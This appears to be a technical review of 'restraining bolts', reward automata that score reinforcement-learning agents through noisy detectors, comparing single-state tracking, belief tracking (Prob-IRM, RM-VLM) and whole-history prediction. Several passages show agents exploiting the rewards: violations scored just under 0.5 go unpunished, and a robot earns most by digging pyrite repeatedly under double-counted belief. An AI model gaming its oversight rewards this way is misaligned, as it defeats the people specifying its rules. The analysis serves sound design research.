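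Another problem is that the paper's formula for the "only once" rule allows repeat visits. It requires the agent to be in the corner at some step and never from the next step on. An agent that has already visited the corner five times can still satisfy this by visiting once more and then leaving for the goal. The formula therefore means "visit the corner at least once, then leave", and the agent can learn to satisfy it without counting visits.

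Limiting the agent to a single step in the corner would not have worked either. An agent that walks into a corner faces a wall and has to turn before leaving, so it spends at least two steps there. The formula would have to allow one unbroken stay and forbid any return.

In Breakout, the DQN agent failed, and the authors planned to try other algorithms. De Giacomo and colleagues' agents had succeeded at a stricter rule, but they learned from five exact numbers rather than images, using n-step Sarsa on a small wall of bricks. Because the 2021 experiment changed the input, the algorithm, the game and the detectors together, its result doesn't show that noisy detection caused the failure. The stated rewards also don't explain the return of −240, because bricks only add points and, under the published algorithm, the bolt can penalize the agent under this rule at most once, when it reports the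 column clear.

### The choice between two corners

The fourth gridworld rule gives the most direct evidence about the effect of penalizing low-confidence detections. It offered the same reward for visiting either the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The bolt's classifier for the top-right corner "worked perfectly", but the one for the bottom-left corner never gave a score above 0.87, so a visit there could never earn the full reward. The A2C agent went to the goal by way of the top-right corner, and the authors credit it with "pro-active efforts" to avoid the corner with the weaker classifier.

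The cost should produce this behaviour, but there may be other reasons for it. According to the authors, the bottom-left fluent was always either present with low confidence or absent. If some of the "absent" readings came while the agent was standing in that corner, those visits earned no reward. An agent would then have preferred the top-right corner even with c set to zero, because it gave reward more reliably.

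The layout of the room may also have favoured the top-right corner. The gridworld resembles Farama's *Empty*, a standard test room with a green goal square and a 6-by-6 version, in which the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal. Verma's CV lists BabyAI, a set of tasks built on the same software, among the project's tools. In the version of the room in rlevo, a programming library, the agent starts at the top left, facing east, and the goal is at the bottom right. From there, the agent needs one turn to reach the goal through the top-right corner, but two through the bottom-left. The extra turn adds a penalty of 1.5, which is enough to decide between two routes with otherwise equal rewards. This explanation is a guess, because Verma and colleagues don't give the agent's starting position or direction.

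The agent may also have chosen that corner by chance. The authors report a single result for this rule, and an agent with no preference would still have had to choose one of the corners.

Two more training runs could have distinguished between these explanations. One would set c to zero and keep everything else the same. The other would swap the quality of the two classifiers to see whether the agent switched corners. The authors report neither run, and they give no results without the confidence cost for any of the other rules.

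### Duties and prohibitions

The charge works differently for required and forbidden actions. The table shows the total reward from the bolt when an agent does *a* once, again with r = 10 and c = 3. Under the "never" rule, the agent receives the reward at the end of an episode if the bolt has not reported *a*.

| Score when the agent does *a* | Rule: eventually *a* | Rule: never *a* |
|---|---|---|
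| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | −3 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 10 |

Under a duty, the agent earns most when the classifier detects the required act with high confidence, whereas under a prohibition it earns most when its violation scores below 0.5. A forbidden act that scores 0.49 counts as absent, so the agent keeps its full reward even though the classifier's estimate of the chance of a violation is almost one half. Whether an agent would deliberately exploit this depends on what it gains from the violation, which a later section works out.

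The experiments did not test this weakness. The only pure prohibition concerned the top-right corner, where the classifier made no mistakes. The fourth rule also barred an agent from the poorly detected corner once it had chosen the other one, but the agent then had nothing to gain by going there.

The authority could add a fourth band, "absent with low confidence", for scores from 0.1 to 0.5, and charge the agent whenever a score falls in it. An agent under a prohibition would then do better in places where the bolt can clearly detect that the agent is obeying. But a prohibition applies at every step, so the charges could accumulate quickly.

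The published algorithm already has this problem with "always" rules. While an agent stays on the edge of the grid, the automaton keeps taking a transition back to the same state, and step 3 subtracts c each time the classifier is unsure. With r = 10, given once at the end, and c = 1, an agent that spends more than ten steps at a score of 0.8 loses more than it gains by obeying. If it leaves the edge, the automaton moves to BROKEN, where fluents no longer matter and c is no longer subtracted. All three agents in the experiment stayed on the edge, so the classifier may have been confident there, or the program used in the experiment may subtract c only when the automaton changes state.

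A fixed penalty also accounts for uncertainty only crudely. Raising a score from 0.55 to 0.87 doesn't reduce the penalty, even though 0.55 is close to a coin toss, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.91 removes the penalty entirely. Verma and colleagues mention that the penalty could vary with the probability. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that fluents scored at 0.87 really hold 87% of the time, a penalty of (1 − score) × r is a natural choice for a rule with one fluent, because a score of 0.87 then gives the agent 87% of the reward. Without calibration, a higher score need not mean a more reliable detection, and the agent receives the full reward wherever the classifier is confidently wrong in the agent's favour.

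These changes to the penalty don't affect how the automaton moves. If a detector gives a forbidden fluent a false score of 0.51, the automaton goes to BROKEN just as it would at 0.99, and the agent sees the same state either way. To preserve the difference in confidence, the bolt would have to keep a probability for each automaton state.

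## Tracking a probability distribution over automaton states

A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each automaton state. Parac and colleagues use one in Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines), a method in which agents learn a reward machine from noisy reports while learning to act on it. They don't discuss restraining bolts, but the part of their method that turns reports into a belief and the belief into rewards works the same way whether the machine is learned or written by hand. A bolt needs only that part, because its authority writes the automaton.

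### From a report to a probability

In Prob-IRM, each fluent has its own yes-or-no detector with a known sensitivity and specificity. The method also needs a prior, which is the probability that the fluent holds before anyone looks at the detector. Bayes' rule combines the three. After a report,

P(fluent | report) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)],

and after silence,

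P(fluent | no report) = (1 − sensitivity) × prior / [(1 − sensitivity) × prior + specificity × (1 − prior)].

Parac and colleagues use the example of a simulated office with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine, so the prior for *coffee* is 2/108. The detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99, yet when it reports coffee, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only 0.65. In 10,800 visits to random cells, the agent would be at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector would correctly report 198 of these. It would also give 106 false alarms in the other 10,600 visits, so 198 of its 304 reports, or 65%, would be correct.

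The office where the agent has to deliver the coffee occupies a single cell, so reports of *office* are less reliable, even from a detector that is also right 99% of the time. By the same formula, such a report is correct with probability 0.48, so a bolt with a cut-off of 0.5 would never register a delivery.

By the same rule, a guest whom the age detector in the first section reports as a minor has a 0.82 probability of being one, while a guest it does not report has a 0.026 probability of being a minor.

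### From probabilities to a belief

A label is the set of fluents that hold at one step. Prob-IRM assumes that the fluents are independent once the reports are known, so the probability of a label L is a product with one factor per fluent: the fluent's probability if it is in L, and 1 minus that probability if it is not. The new belief b′ then follows from the old belief b:

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · P(L) · [δ(q, L) = q′],

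where the sum runs over all states q and all labels L, and the bracket is 1 if the automaton moves from q to q′ on L and 0 otherwise. In effect, the program runs the automaton from every state at once, on every possible label, and adds up the probability that arrives at each state. With the office's eight fluents there are 256 labels, which is no burden for a computer, but the number doubles with each further fluent.

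The coffee errand has four states. The agent begins in START and moves to HAS COFFEE when *coffee* holds. From there it moves to DONE when *office* holds. If both hold at the same step, it goes straight from START to DONE. Walking into a decoration leads to FAILED. The table shows how the belief changes during a successful delivery in which both detectors report correctly. The first two rows are Parac and colleagues' example. The third continues it with the same formulas, skipping two steps on the way to the office that barely change the belief.

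| After | START | HAS COFFEE | DONE | FAILED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Report of *coffee* | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Report of *office* | 0.3485 | 0.3383 | 0.3131 | 0 |

In the second row, the coffee report has a 0.6513 probability of being true, so the probability of START falls to 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513) = 0.3486. Nearly all the rest moves to HAS COFFEE. In the third row, 48% of the probability in HAS COFFEE moves to DONE.

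Under this update, probability that reaches an absorbing state never leaves it. A long run of contrary reports can make the probability of DONE or FAILED grow more slowly but cannot reduce it.

### Rewards from changes in belief

In Prob-IRM, finishing the task is worth 1 and failing it is worth −1. Since the program doesn't know which state the machine is in, it pays the expected reward, and for these values the expectation reduces to

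reward = [b′(DONE) − b(DONE)] − [b′(FAILED) − b(FAILED)].

The agent earns reward when the probability of DONE rises and loses reward when the probability of FAILED rises. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode, so the total reward is the final probability of DONE minus the final probability of FAILED, less the same difference at the start of the episode.

In the example above, the agent receives 0.31, even though it completed the errand without a mistake and its detectors made no errors. The detectors are not reliable enough to establish this. The shortfall is larger for longer duties because the probabilities of the required events multiply, even when every report is correct.

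Prob-IRM also gives early rewards of the kind used in the bolt experiments. Each state's potential is the number of states minus the length of the shortest path to DONE. The potential of a belief, Φ(b), is the average of these values weighted by b, and the extra reward is

γ Φ(b′) − Φ(b).

Suppose the agent is first certain that the automaton is in START, then considers HAS COFFEE and DONE equally likely. The potentials are 3 for START, 3 for HAS COFFEE and 4 for DONE, so with γ = 0.9 the extra reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

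Two details of this scheme would matter to an authority that copied it. First, START and HAS COFFEE have the same potential, because the direct transition puts both one step away from DONE. The shaping term therefore gives no bonus for fetching the coffee, the step that most needed one. Second, FAILED has a potential of minus infinity, since no path leads from it to DONE. This is harmless until the agent fails if the state is known, but under a belief over states, any nonzero probability of failure would make the potential of the whole belief infinite. Parac and colleagues substitute a large finite number, whose size determines the penalty for a 1% probability of failure.

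### A bolt that sends a belief

The authority would run the update on its own detectors' readings and send the agent the resulting probabilities instead of q. For the two-guest party rule, the agent would receive 17 probabilities. The authority would give each rule's reward in proportion to the probability that the rule's automaton is in an accepting state. If the bolt has several rules, the authority can keep a separate distribution for each, because the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards.

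Tracking probabilities gives the agent's designer more work, because a list of probabilities has endless possible values and doesn't fit into the tables that simple learning algorithms use, as a single integer does. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, the first version of Prob-IRM, kept the tables and truncated each probability to a fixed number of decimals. The 2026 version uses a neural network that takes the probabilities as input alongside the agent's observations.

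Suppose the bolt for the rule against serving alcohol to minors recognises beer perfectly and uses the age detector described above. Each beer served then multiplies the belief in KEPT by the probability that the guest is not a minor.

| Event | Single state | Belief in KEPT |
|---|---|---|
| One beer, guest not reported as a minor | KEPT | 0.97 |
| One beer, guest reported as a minor | BROKEN | 0.18 |
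| Twenty beers, no guest reported | KEPT | 0.59 |

Tracking a belief helps most clearly after one false alarm, when a robot that tracks a single state has nothing left to lose but a robot that tracks a belief still has 18% of the reward r at stake. Suppose one more beer remains, a delivery is worth 1, and the robot can tell from its own features that the guest is a minor. Serving would lower the belief in KEPT by 74% on average, so the robot refuses if r is above about 7.4. The incentive fades quickly, and after two false alarms r would have to exceed 41.

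However, an obedient robot does not necessarily earn more with a belief than with a single state. Suppose a robot serves twenty beers, all to adults, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a single state, it has a 36% chance of ending in KEPT. With a belief, its final probability of KEPT averages 26%, so it earns less. The update assumes that one in five of the guests served is a minor, which is true of the guests at the party but not of those this robot chooses to serve.

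### The Prob-IRM experiments

Parac and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In the office world, the agent sees its own position and moves one cell at a time. Its three tasks are to deliver coffee, to deliver coffee and mail, and to visit locations A, B, C and D in order. Each office result is an average over five sets of ten random maps. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball floating among twelve moving balls of six colours, and it has to touch certain colours in order. They used WaterWorld to test whether the method works when positions and speeds vary continuously.

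The experiments compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. The first gave the agent a correct, handwritten machine and a belief over its states. The second was ISA, which treats every report as correct. The third was a recurrent neural network, which has its own memory but no machine.

Parać and colleagues describe the noise levels as sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and call the last a 20% error rate. In their 2024 paper, they explain that these figures are probabilities calculated with Bayes' rule, and that the experimenters choose the sensor's sensitivity and specificity to produce them. For something found in 2 of 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 requires a detector that is right at 99.5% of steps, and 0.9 requires 99.8%. At 0.8, one in five positive reports is false because the thing being detected is rare, but the detector is wrong at only about one step in 200.

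In the main tests only the detector for the first required event was noisy, or two detectors in the case of coffee and mail.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Succeeded at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail | Succeeded at all levels | Worse still | Failed |
| A, B, C, D in order | Succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Did not converge | Failed |
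| Red, green, blue | Succeeded at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Much slower |
| Red, green, blue, with green after red | Succeeded at all levels | Much worse than without noise | Slower, but succeeded |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeded at all levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

Prob-IRM generally came close to the handwritten machine's performance, although it took longer on several tasks because it first had to find a machine. The weaker result on the four locations came from one particularly hard set of maps. ISA failed on the four-colour task because its learning program ran out of time, not because of noise. The early rewards sped up learning on the coffee errand at every noise level but made little difference to the final result.

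The decline described earlier on sequences of four and five locations comes mainly from learning the automaton, because error-free training examples become harder to find as sequences get longer. An authority that writes its own automaton avoids this problem, but the belief still shrinks over a long sequence.

#### Belief against a cut-off

Parac and colleagues tested a cut-off in place of the belief on the coffee errand, with noise on all the relevant detectors and a confidence of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 made learning impossible. They conclude that a cut-off needs careful tuning or exact knowledge of the noise, and that a belief needs neither.

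The second half of this conclusion overstates how much tuning the belief avoids. With a yes-or-no detector, a fluent's probability takes only two values, here 0.8 after a report and almost 0 when there is none. Any cut-off between the two gives the same result, and any cut-off above 0.8 rejects all reports. Anyone who can compute the belief already has these two numbers, because the update uses them, and could put the cut-off between them. Tracking the belief avoids tuning only where the probabilities vary from step to step, as the scores of an image classifier do.

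On this errand, at least, Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA seems to come more from its learning program than from the belief. The agents with the 0.7 cut-off tracked a single state, as ISA's agents do, and still did well with more noisy detectors than ISA faced in the main tests. Unlike ISA, they had a learning program that tolerates faulty examples. The source of the advantage matters for a bolt because it would use the belief but not the learning program.

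#### Trained classifiers

In another test on the coffee errand, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with simple linear classifiers, which they trained on 1,000 episodes of random movement. The table gives each classifier's F1 score over ten training runs. F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) with sensitivity, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Fluent | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
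|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Coffee | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Location D | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Location B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Location C | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Location A | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Office | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Decoration | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Here both methods did worse than they had with simulated detectors, and Prob-IRM ended slightly below the handwritten machine. The worst classifier was the one for decorations, the only thing in the office that the agent must avoid. Tracking a belief over the states of a correct automaton did not make up for this weakness. This experiment is probably the closest to a real bolt, whose authority would rely on trained classifiers of uneven quality.

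#### The leak into the accepting state

The handwritten machine performed worse than a learned one on the coffee errand when all the relevant detectors were noisy. Parac and colleagues attribute this to probability leaking through the direct transition from START to DONE.

The paper's own figures suggest that this leak is very small when the detectors are silent. With probabilities of 0.0002 for coffee and 0.0001 for the office, the direct transition moves a probability of 0.00000002 per step, or 0.00001 over a full episode of 500 steps. Separate false alarms should do far more harm. At a confidence of 0.8, the accuracies implied by the two priors would produce about two false reports of coffee and one of the office over 500 steps of wandering. If a false report of coffee comes before the one of the office, the two raise the belief in DONE to 0.64, above the 0.5 at which the program stops.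 That route goes through HAS COFFEE and would exist without the direct transition. The published explanation could still be right, because the detectors in the experiment may have assigned different probabilities from those in the worked example.

In both cases, the problem arises because the belief that the automaton is in an absorbing state can only grow, and a rule triggers when that belief passes a fixed level. An authority that stopped its robot once the belief in BROKEN reached one half would have the same problem.

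### Belief and single-state tracking on the same machine

Comparisons between Prob-IRM and ISA change both the machine and the tracking. For a bolt, the relevant comparison keeps a correct machine fixed and changes only the tracking. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *RM-VLM*, using a grid world with red, green and blue circles and triangles. The Logic task was to visit all six objects, with reds before blues and blues before greens. The Safety task was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order without touching a triangle, so it includes a prohibition. They randomly flipped each fluent's reported value during both training and testing, and judged success by what the agent had actually done.

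They compared three ways of tracking the machine's state: a single state, updated as if every report were correct; the independent belief update that Prob-IRM uses; and a fuller update of their own. The table gives the share of successful episodes, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Reports flipped | Single state | Independent belief | Fuller belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
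| Logic | 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 2% | 0.55 | **0.00** | 0.79 |
| Logic | 5% | 0.16 | **0.00** | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 2% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 5% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The independent belief helped on Safety once 2% of reports were wrong. On Logic, it did worse than trusting every report, and it failed completely when 2% of reports were wrong.

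Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute the collapse to a flat prior, which spreads the belief over many states. If "flat" means that each fluent has a prior of one half, the arithmetic supports this explanation. When a detector with a 2% error rate reports nothing, the fluent would still hold with probability 0.02. Over 47 steps, the average episode length in their training data, the chance that the fluent held undetected at least once would reach 61%. Prob-IRM instead sets each prior to the fluent's actual frequency, which is about 5% of steps for a colour in this grid. The probability that the fluent holds when the detector reports nothing is then about 0.001. The result is therefore a strong reason to choose priors carefully, but it probably makes Prob-IRM itself look worse than it is.

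The fuller update differs from the independent one in two respects. It uses a separate prior for each automaton state, and this prior covers whole labels, so it can rule out impossible combinations. It then weighs each possible label by how well it explains all the reports together:

b′(q′) ∝ Σ b(q) · P(L | q) · [δ(q, L) = q′] · P(reports | L),

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example from *RM-VLM*, the agent has to reach a red object and the detectors report *red* but no shape. Every object in the grid has a shape, so the report is suspect. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, the fuller update puts the probability of success at 6%. If the detectors report *red* and *circle*, it is 84%. The independent update, given the correct prior for *red*, would arrive at 37% in the first case because it considers each fluent alone.

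The rescaling also lets later reports correct earlier ones. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, evidence that it is still locked can lower the probability that it opened a moment ago, even if "opened" is an absorbing state. The authority has to supply the priors this requires. A language model given a description of the environment and the machine produced priors that matched the experts' in 119 of 120 runs.

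### What the authority would have to know

Prob-IRM needs the true outcome of each episode to sort its training examples, decide when to learn a new machine, and end episodes. The belief update and the reward formula don't use it, so an authority with a handwritten automaton can run a belief-based bolt without knowing the true outcome.

It loses a way to check the belief. For each episode, Prob-IRM computes an error of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the belief gave to the true outcome, and it considers a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a p of 0.55. An authority could apply the same measure to its detectors if a person reviewed recordings of a few evenings. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, the source of the independent update, agents receive the true rewards during training, so a faulty belief can mislead them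 about their situation but not about what is rewarded, whereas under a bolt it misleads the agent about both.

The authority also has to know its detectors' error rates, which it can measure on a sample of labelled recordings. In the *RM-VLM* experiments, these estimates did not have to be exact. On Logic with 5% of reports flipped, an update that assumed half the true rate did as well as one that assumed the right rate (0.54 against 0.52). But an update that assumed twice the true rate scored 0.00, because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

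The prior is the hardest of these quantities to supply because it depends on what the agent does. Prob-IRM measures how often each fluent occurs in the environment, which makes sense for a coffee machine. For a prohibition, the relevant frequency is how often the agent does the forbidden thing, which is what the authority wants to find out, so any fixed prior is a guess about how obedient the agent is. Suppose the robot learns to refuse most minors, so that they make up 2% of the guests it serves instead of 20%. A report of a minor is then correct only 27% of the time, but an authority that keeps the old prior still treats it as 82% certain and punishes the robot accordingly. Lowering the prior to 2% is fair to this robot but lenient to one that goes back to serving everyone, which would lose only 27% of its remaining reward for each minor the detector reports.

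Independence between fluents is also doubtful at a party. If one camera watches both the glass and the guest, dim light will degrade both reports at once. The problem is worse when the detectors are unsure which guest did something. Suppose they give Anna and Ben a probability of 0.5 each of having taken the only glass on the tray. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both took it and a 25% chance that neither did, although exactly one of them has it. The whole-label prior from *RM-VLM* could exclude these cases if the authority listed the possible combinations. It would not help with errors that persist over time, because both updates treat each new report as independent evidence, even when the camera repeats the same mistake about the same guest.

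## When repeated detections make the same mistake

A camera that misclassifies Ben as a minor at eight o'clock will probably do so again at nine, because his face is the same. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each detection error is independent of earlier ones, but repeated errors have different effects. Suppose the robot serves five beers to one guest, and the bolt uses the age detector from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

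| | Fresh errors | Repeating errors |
|---|---|---|
| The guest is an adult: chance of a false BROKEN | 23% | 5% |
| The guest is a minor: chance that the detector misses all five servings | 0.001% | 10% |

When errors repeat, serving the same person again does not increase the risk of a false alarm. Twenty beers shared among four adults then carry a 19% risk of a false BROKEN, compared with 64% when each detection errs independently. But if the detector misses a minor on the first serving, it also misses every later serving to that minor that evening.

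A belief over automaton states should depend on which kind of error the detector makes, but the independent update produces the same belief for both kinds. Li, Chen and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Some earlier methods for small, discrete worlds avoided the problem by counting the evidence from each location only once. This isn't practical when the agent works from camera images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice.

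### The problem as a POMDP

In Li and colleagues' setting, a reward machine bases the agent's rewards on the true fluents, which the agent cannot see. The agent instead has an "abstraction model", which is any program, such as an image classifier, that estimates something relevant to the task from the agent's history of observations and actions. The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterwards.

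Their first theorem shows that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are the pairs (s, q) of world state and machine state, and whose observations are the agent's own. "Equivalent" means every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that acts identically after the same history and earns the same expected reward.

The abstraction model is not part of this POMDP. A second theorem therefore shows that replacing the model with another one, however bad, does not change the optimal behaviour. The model computes its output from the history, which the policy also receives, so a policy can always reproduce a good model's output or ignore a bad one's.

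A third theorem concerns an agent that can also see the true fluents. If the agent already observes the full state of the world, seeing them makes no difference, because they follow from the state. Otherwise, seeing them can help a great deal. Suppose the world stays in one of two states, which are equally likely and look the same. Action 0 earns a reward of 1 in state 0, and action 1 earns it in state 1. An agent that can only guess is right half the time, while an agent that sees a fluent that is true only in state 0 can earn the reward at every step.

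The second theorem does not apply to a restraining bolt, for two reasons. The bolt's detectors determine the reward, so replacing a detector changes which behaviour earns it. The detectors also detect facts that may be missing from the agent's history, so the automaton state can give the agent new information, as the visible fluent does in the two-state example.

### Three ways to estimate the automaton state

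The ideal estimate is P(q | h), the probability of each automaton state q given the agent's whole history h. Li and colleagues compare three ways of approximating it. Two appeared in the previous section: tracking a single state by taking each label at face value, which they call Naive, and the independent belief update. The third, Temporal Dependency Modelling, predicts the belief directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network trained on histories labelled with the true automaton state.

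Their running example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. Four cells of a small grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless. The robot knows where it is but cannot tell the metals apart. It has only a fixed probability that each cell contains gold, and for one of the pyrite cells that probability is 0.6.

With single-state tracking and a cut-off of 0.5, one dig at that cell puts the machine in the state "has gold", and the robot sets off for the depot with pyrite.

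The independent update goes wrong at a cell with a gold probability of 0.3. After one dig, the belief in having gold is 0.3. After two, it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is

1 − 0.7^k,

which reaches 0.97 at ten digs. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't. Further digs reveal nothing new, so the belief should stay at 0.3. (This cell must in fact contain pyrite, because the cut-off of 0.5 is right about every cell except the one at 0.6.)

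Parac and colleagues found the same effect in their method, Prob-IRM. In their example, an agent stays at a coffee machine because it keeps walking into a wall. The detector reports coffee each time, and the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96. They call this overestimation, but whether the belief is too high depends on which kind of error the detector makes. The table compares the update with the correct probabilities for both kinds, using their prior of 2/108 and their sensitivity and specificity of 0.99.

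| Reports from the same cell | Correct if errors repeat | Correct if errors are fresh | Independent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0.65 | 0.995 | 0.88 |
| Coffee, coffee, coffee | 0.65 | Over 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Coffee, nothing | Cannot happen | 0.02 | 0.65 |

If the detector's errors are independent from one look to the next, a second report is real evidence, and the update gives it too little weight. If the second look finds nothing, the two readings cancel and the probability should return to the prior, but the update leaves it at 0.65. The independent update is therefore wrong whether the detector repeats its errors or not. It treats the presence of coffee, as well as the errors, as independent at each step, so every step counts as a new 65% chance that there is coffee, although the coffee machine is either there or not.

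### Consistency

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some abstraction model would make it output exactly P(q | h) for every possible history. Whole-history prediction is consistent whether or not the agent observes the full state of the world. The other two methods are consistent only when it does, because a perfect model could then compute the true fluents.

Two short counterexamples rule out the others. In the first, the world again has two hidden states, and fluent A holds at every step in state 0 and never in state 1. The rule is "eventually A", so the automaton moves from PENDING to MET when A holds. If the agent's observations reveal nothing, the correct belief in MET stays at 0.5, but single-state tracking can only give 0 or 1.

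For the independent update, suppose each observation reveals the hidden state with probability one half. The first observation reveals nothing, and the second reveals state 1. After the first, the correct belief in MET is 0.5. After the second, the agent knows that A has never held, so the belief should drop to 0. But MET is absorbing and the update never removes probability from an absorbing state, so the belief stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the model outputs.

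The gold mine and this counterexample show two different faults, which need different repairs. Counting evidence twice is easier to fix, at least when the program can recognise a repeat. The whole-history version that Li and colleagues built for the gold mine is the same as the independent update, except that it updates the belief only at the first dig in each cell.

Withdrawing a belief requires something like the fuller update from Parac and Ardon's *RM-VLM*. If the authority's prior specifies that A stays true once it has become true, the revealing observation correctly lowers the belief in MET to 0. But this update still double counts. With a prior of one half for A in PENDING, two uninformative observations would raise the belief in MET from 0.5 to 0.75.

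Consistency is a weak requirement. To prove that whole-history prediction is consistent, it is enough to choose the model that outputs the right answer. All three methods are consistent in the gold mine because the mining robot knows its exact position, yet two of them still fail there because their abstraction model is imperfect. An authority can use consistency to rule out methods that can never be right in a partly hidden world, but not to estimate how wrong a real detector will make the remaining methods.

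### Gridworld and robot experiments

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the gold mine and in three larger simulated worlds:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road, picks up a package and returns home, earning 1 for each stage. If it has run a red light, it receives a penalty on reaching home. Its only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection.
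- In Kitchen, the agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, which then earns 1. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the agent can see this only from inside the kitchen. Opening the door and doing each chore cost 0.05 apiece.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, drives to the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal. There are 18 possible colours, and touching a wrong pillar costs 0.2.

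The abstraction models for these three worlds were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per world, with true labels. All three methods used the same data. The errors in Traffic Light and Kitchen came from what the agent could not see. A shortage of data cannot explain them, because in those two worlds the networks also kept learning from the agent's own experience.

| World | Single state | Independent belief | Whole history |
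|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs at the nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | **Reverses through the intersection, even on red** | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | **Wanders outside the kitchen** | Enters and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

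Double counting is clearest in the agent that wandered outside the kitchen. At every step, its model gave each chore a 1/3 chance of being done, and the update treated these chances as independent. After t steps, the belief that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, the belief that all three are done is about 95%, but the true probability is 1/27, or about 4%.

Single-state tracking succeeded in the kitchen because it rounds a probability of 1/3 down to "not done", so the agent goes in to look. But the same rounding causes the dangerous driving. The chance that an unseen light is red is usually below one half, so the tracker records no violation and the agent reverses through. The independent belief avoids this because it keeps the probability of a violation instead of rounding it, and a single crossing gives it little evidence to count twice.

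In Colour Matching, the detectors were least certain when the car was at the maximum distance that counts as touching a pillar. The agents learned to drive closer, which removed the uncertainty. On recordings of random driving, where no agent was steering towards clear readings, only whole-history prediction estimated the automaton state accurately. It was also the most accurate method in every other world.

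Whole-history agents performed about as well as agents that could see the true fluents. Recurrent networks without a reward machine made little progress anywhere. These results are averages over eight training runs.

Another test in Traffic Light used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model with no special training for the task, in place of the trained detector. The first two methods worked almost as well with GPT-4o as with the trained detector. An authority using such a model for a bolt would not need to train a classifier for each fluent, but a general model can also misread the same scene repeatedly.

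### Wrong beliefs with correct rewards

All these agents trained on true rewards. The robot that delivered pyrite received nothing for it. The driver was penalized for every red light it ran, including those it could not see, and the agent outside the kitchen received no reward for wandering. Their failures came from wrong beliefs. By the second theorem, the best policy was the same under all three methods, so each agent was doing badly by its own rewards.

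The agents could in principle have learned to disregard the belief, since the mining robot had a record of the cells where it had already dug and the other agents had recurrent networks that could remember past observations. They did not, perhaps because the belief is a much easier input to learn from. After ten steps outside the kitchen, the belief is almost the same as when the chores really are done. To tell the two cases apart, the policy must rely on its own memory, and training passed corrections back through only four steps of that memory. The agents that had only memory did poorly, which fits this explanation.

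If the rewards are correct, an agent with a better memory or learning algorithm could overcome a bad belief, because doing so would earn it more reward.

### Wrong payments

A bolt has no true rewards to give. Suppose it pays the mining robot in proportion to its own belief, as described in the previous section, and makes the double-counting mistake. To keep the example short, leave out the delivery and let the rule be "eventually dig up gold", with r = 10. The k-th dig at the cell with a gold probability of 0.3 then earns

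r · 0.3 · 0.7^(k−1).

| Digs at the pyrite cell | Belief in MET | Total payment | Payment on a correct belief | Reward on the true fluents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0 |

If each dig carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot does best by digging ten times at the pyrite cell, for a net reward of 8.7. Now suppose a second cell does contain gold and is assigned a gold probability of 0.9, but walking there carries a penalty of 2. Going there and digging twice would bring a net reward of 7.7, so the robot stays at the pyrite. If the bolt counted the evidence correctly, digging again at the pyrite cell would add no reward, so the robot would dig there once and then walk to the gold.

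This robot behaves like the one in the experiment, but more training will not correct its behavior, because repeated digging is now the optimal policy and a better learner would find it sooner.

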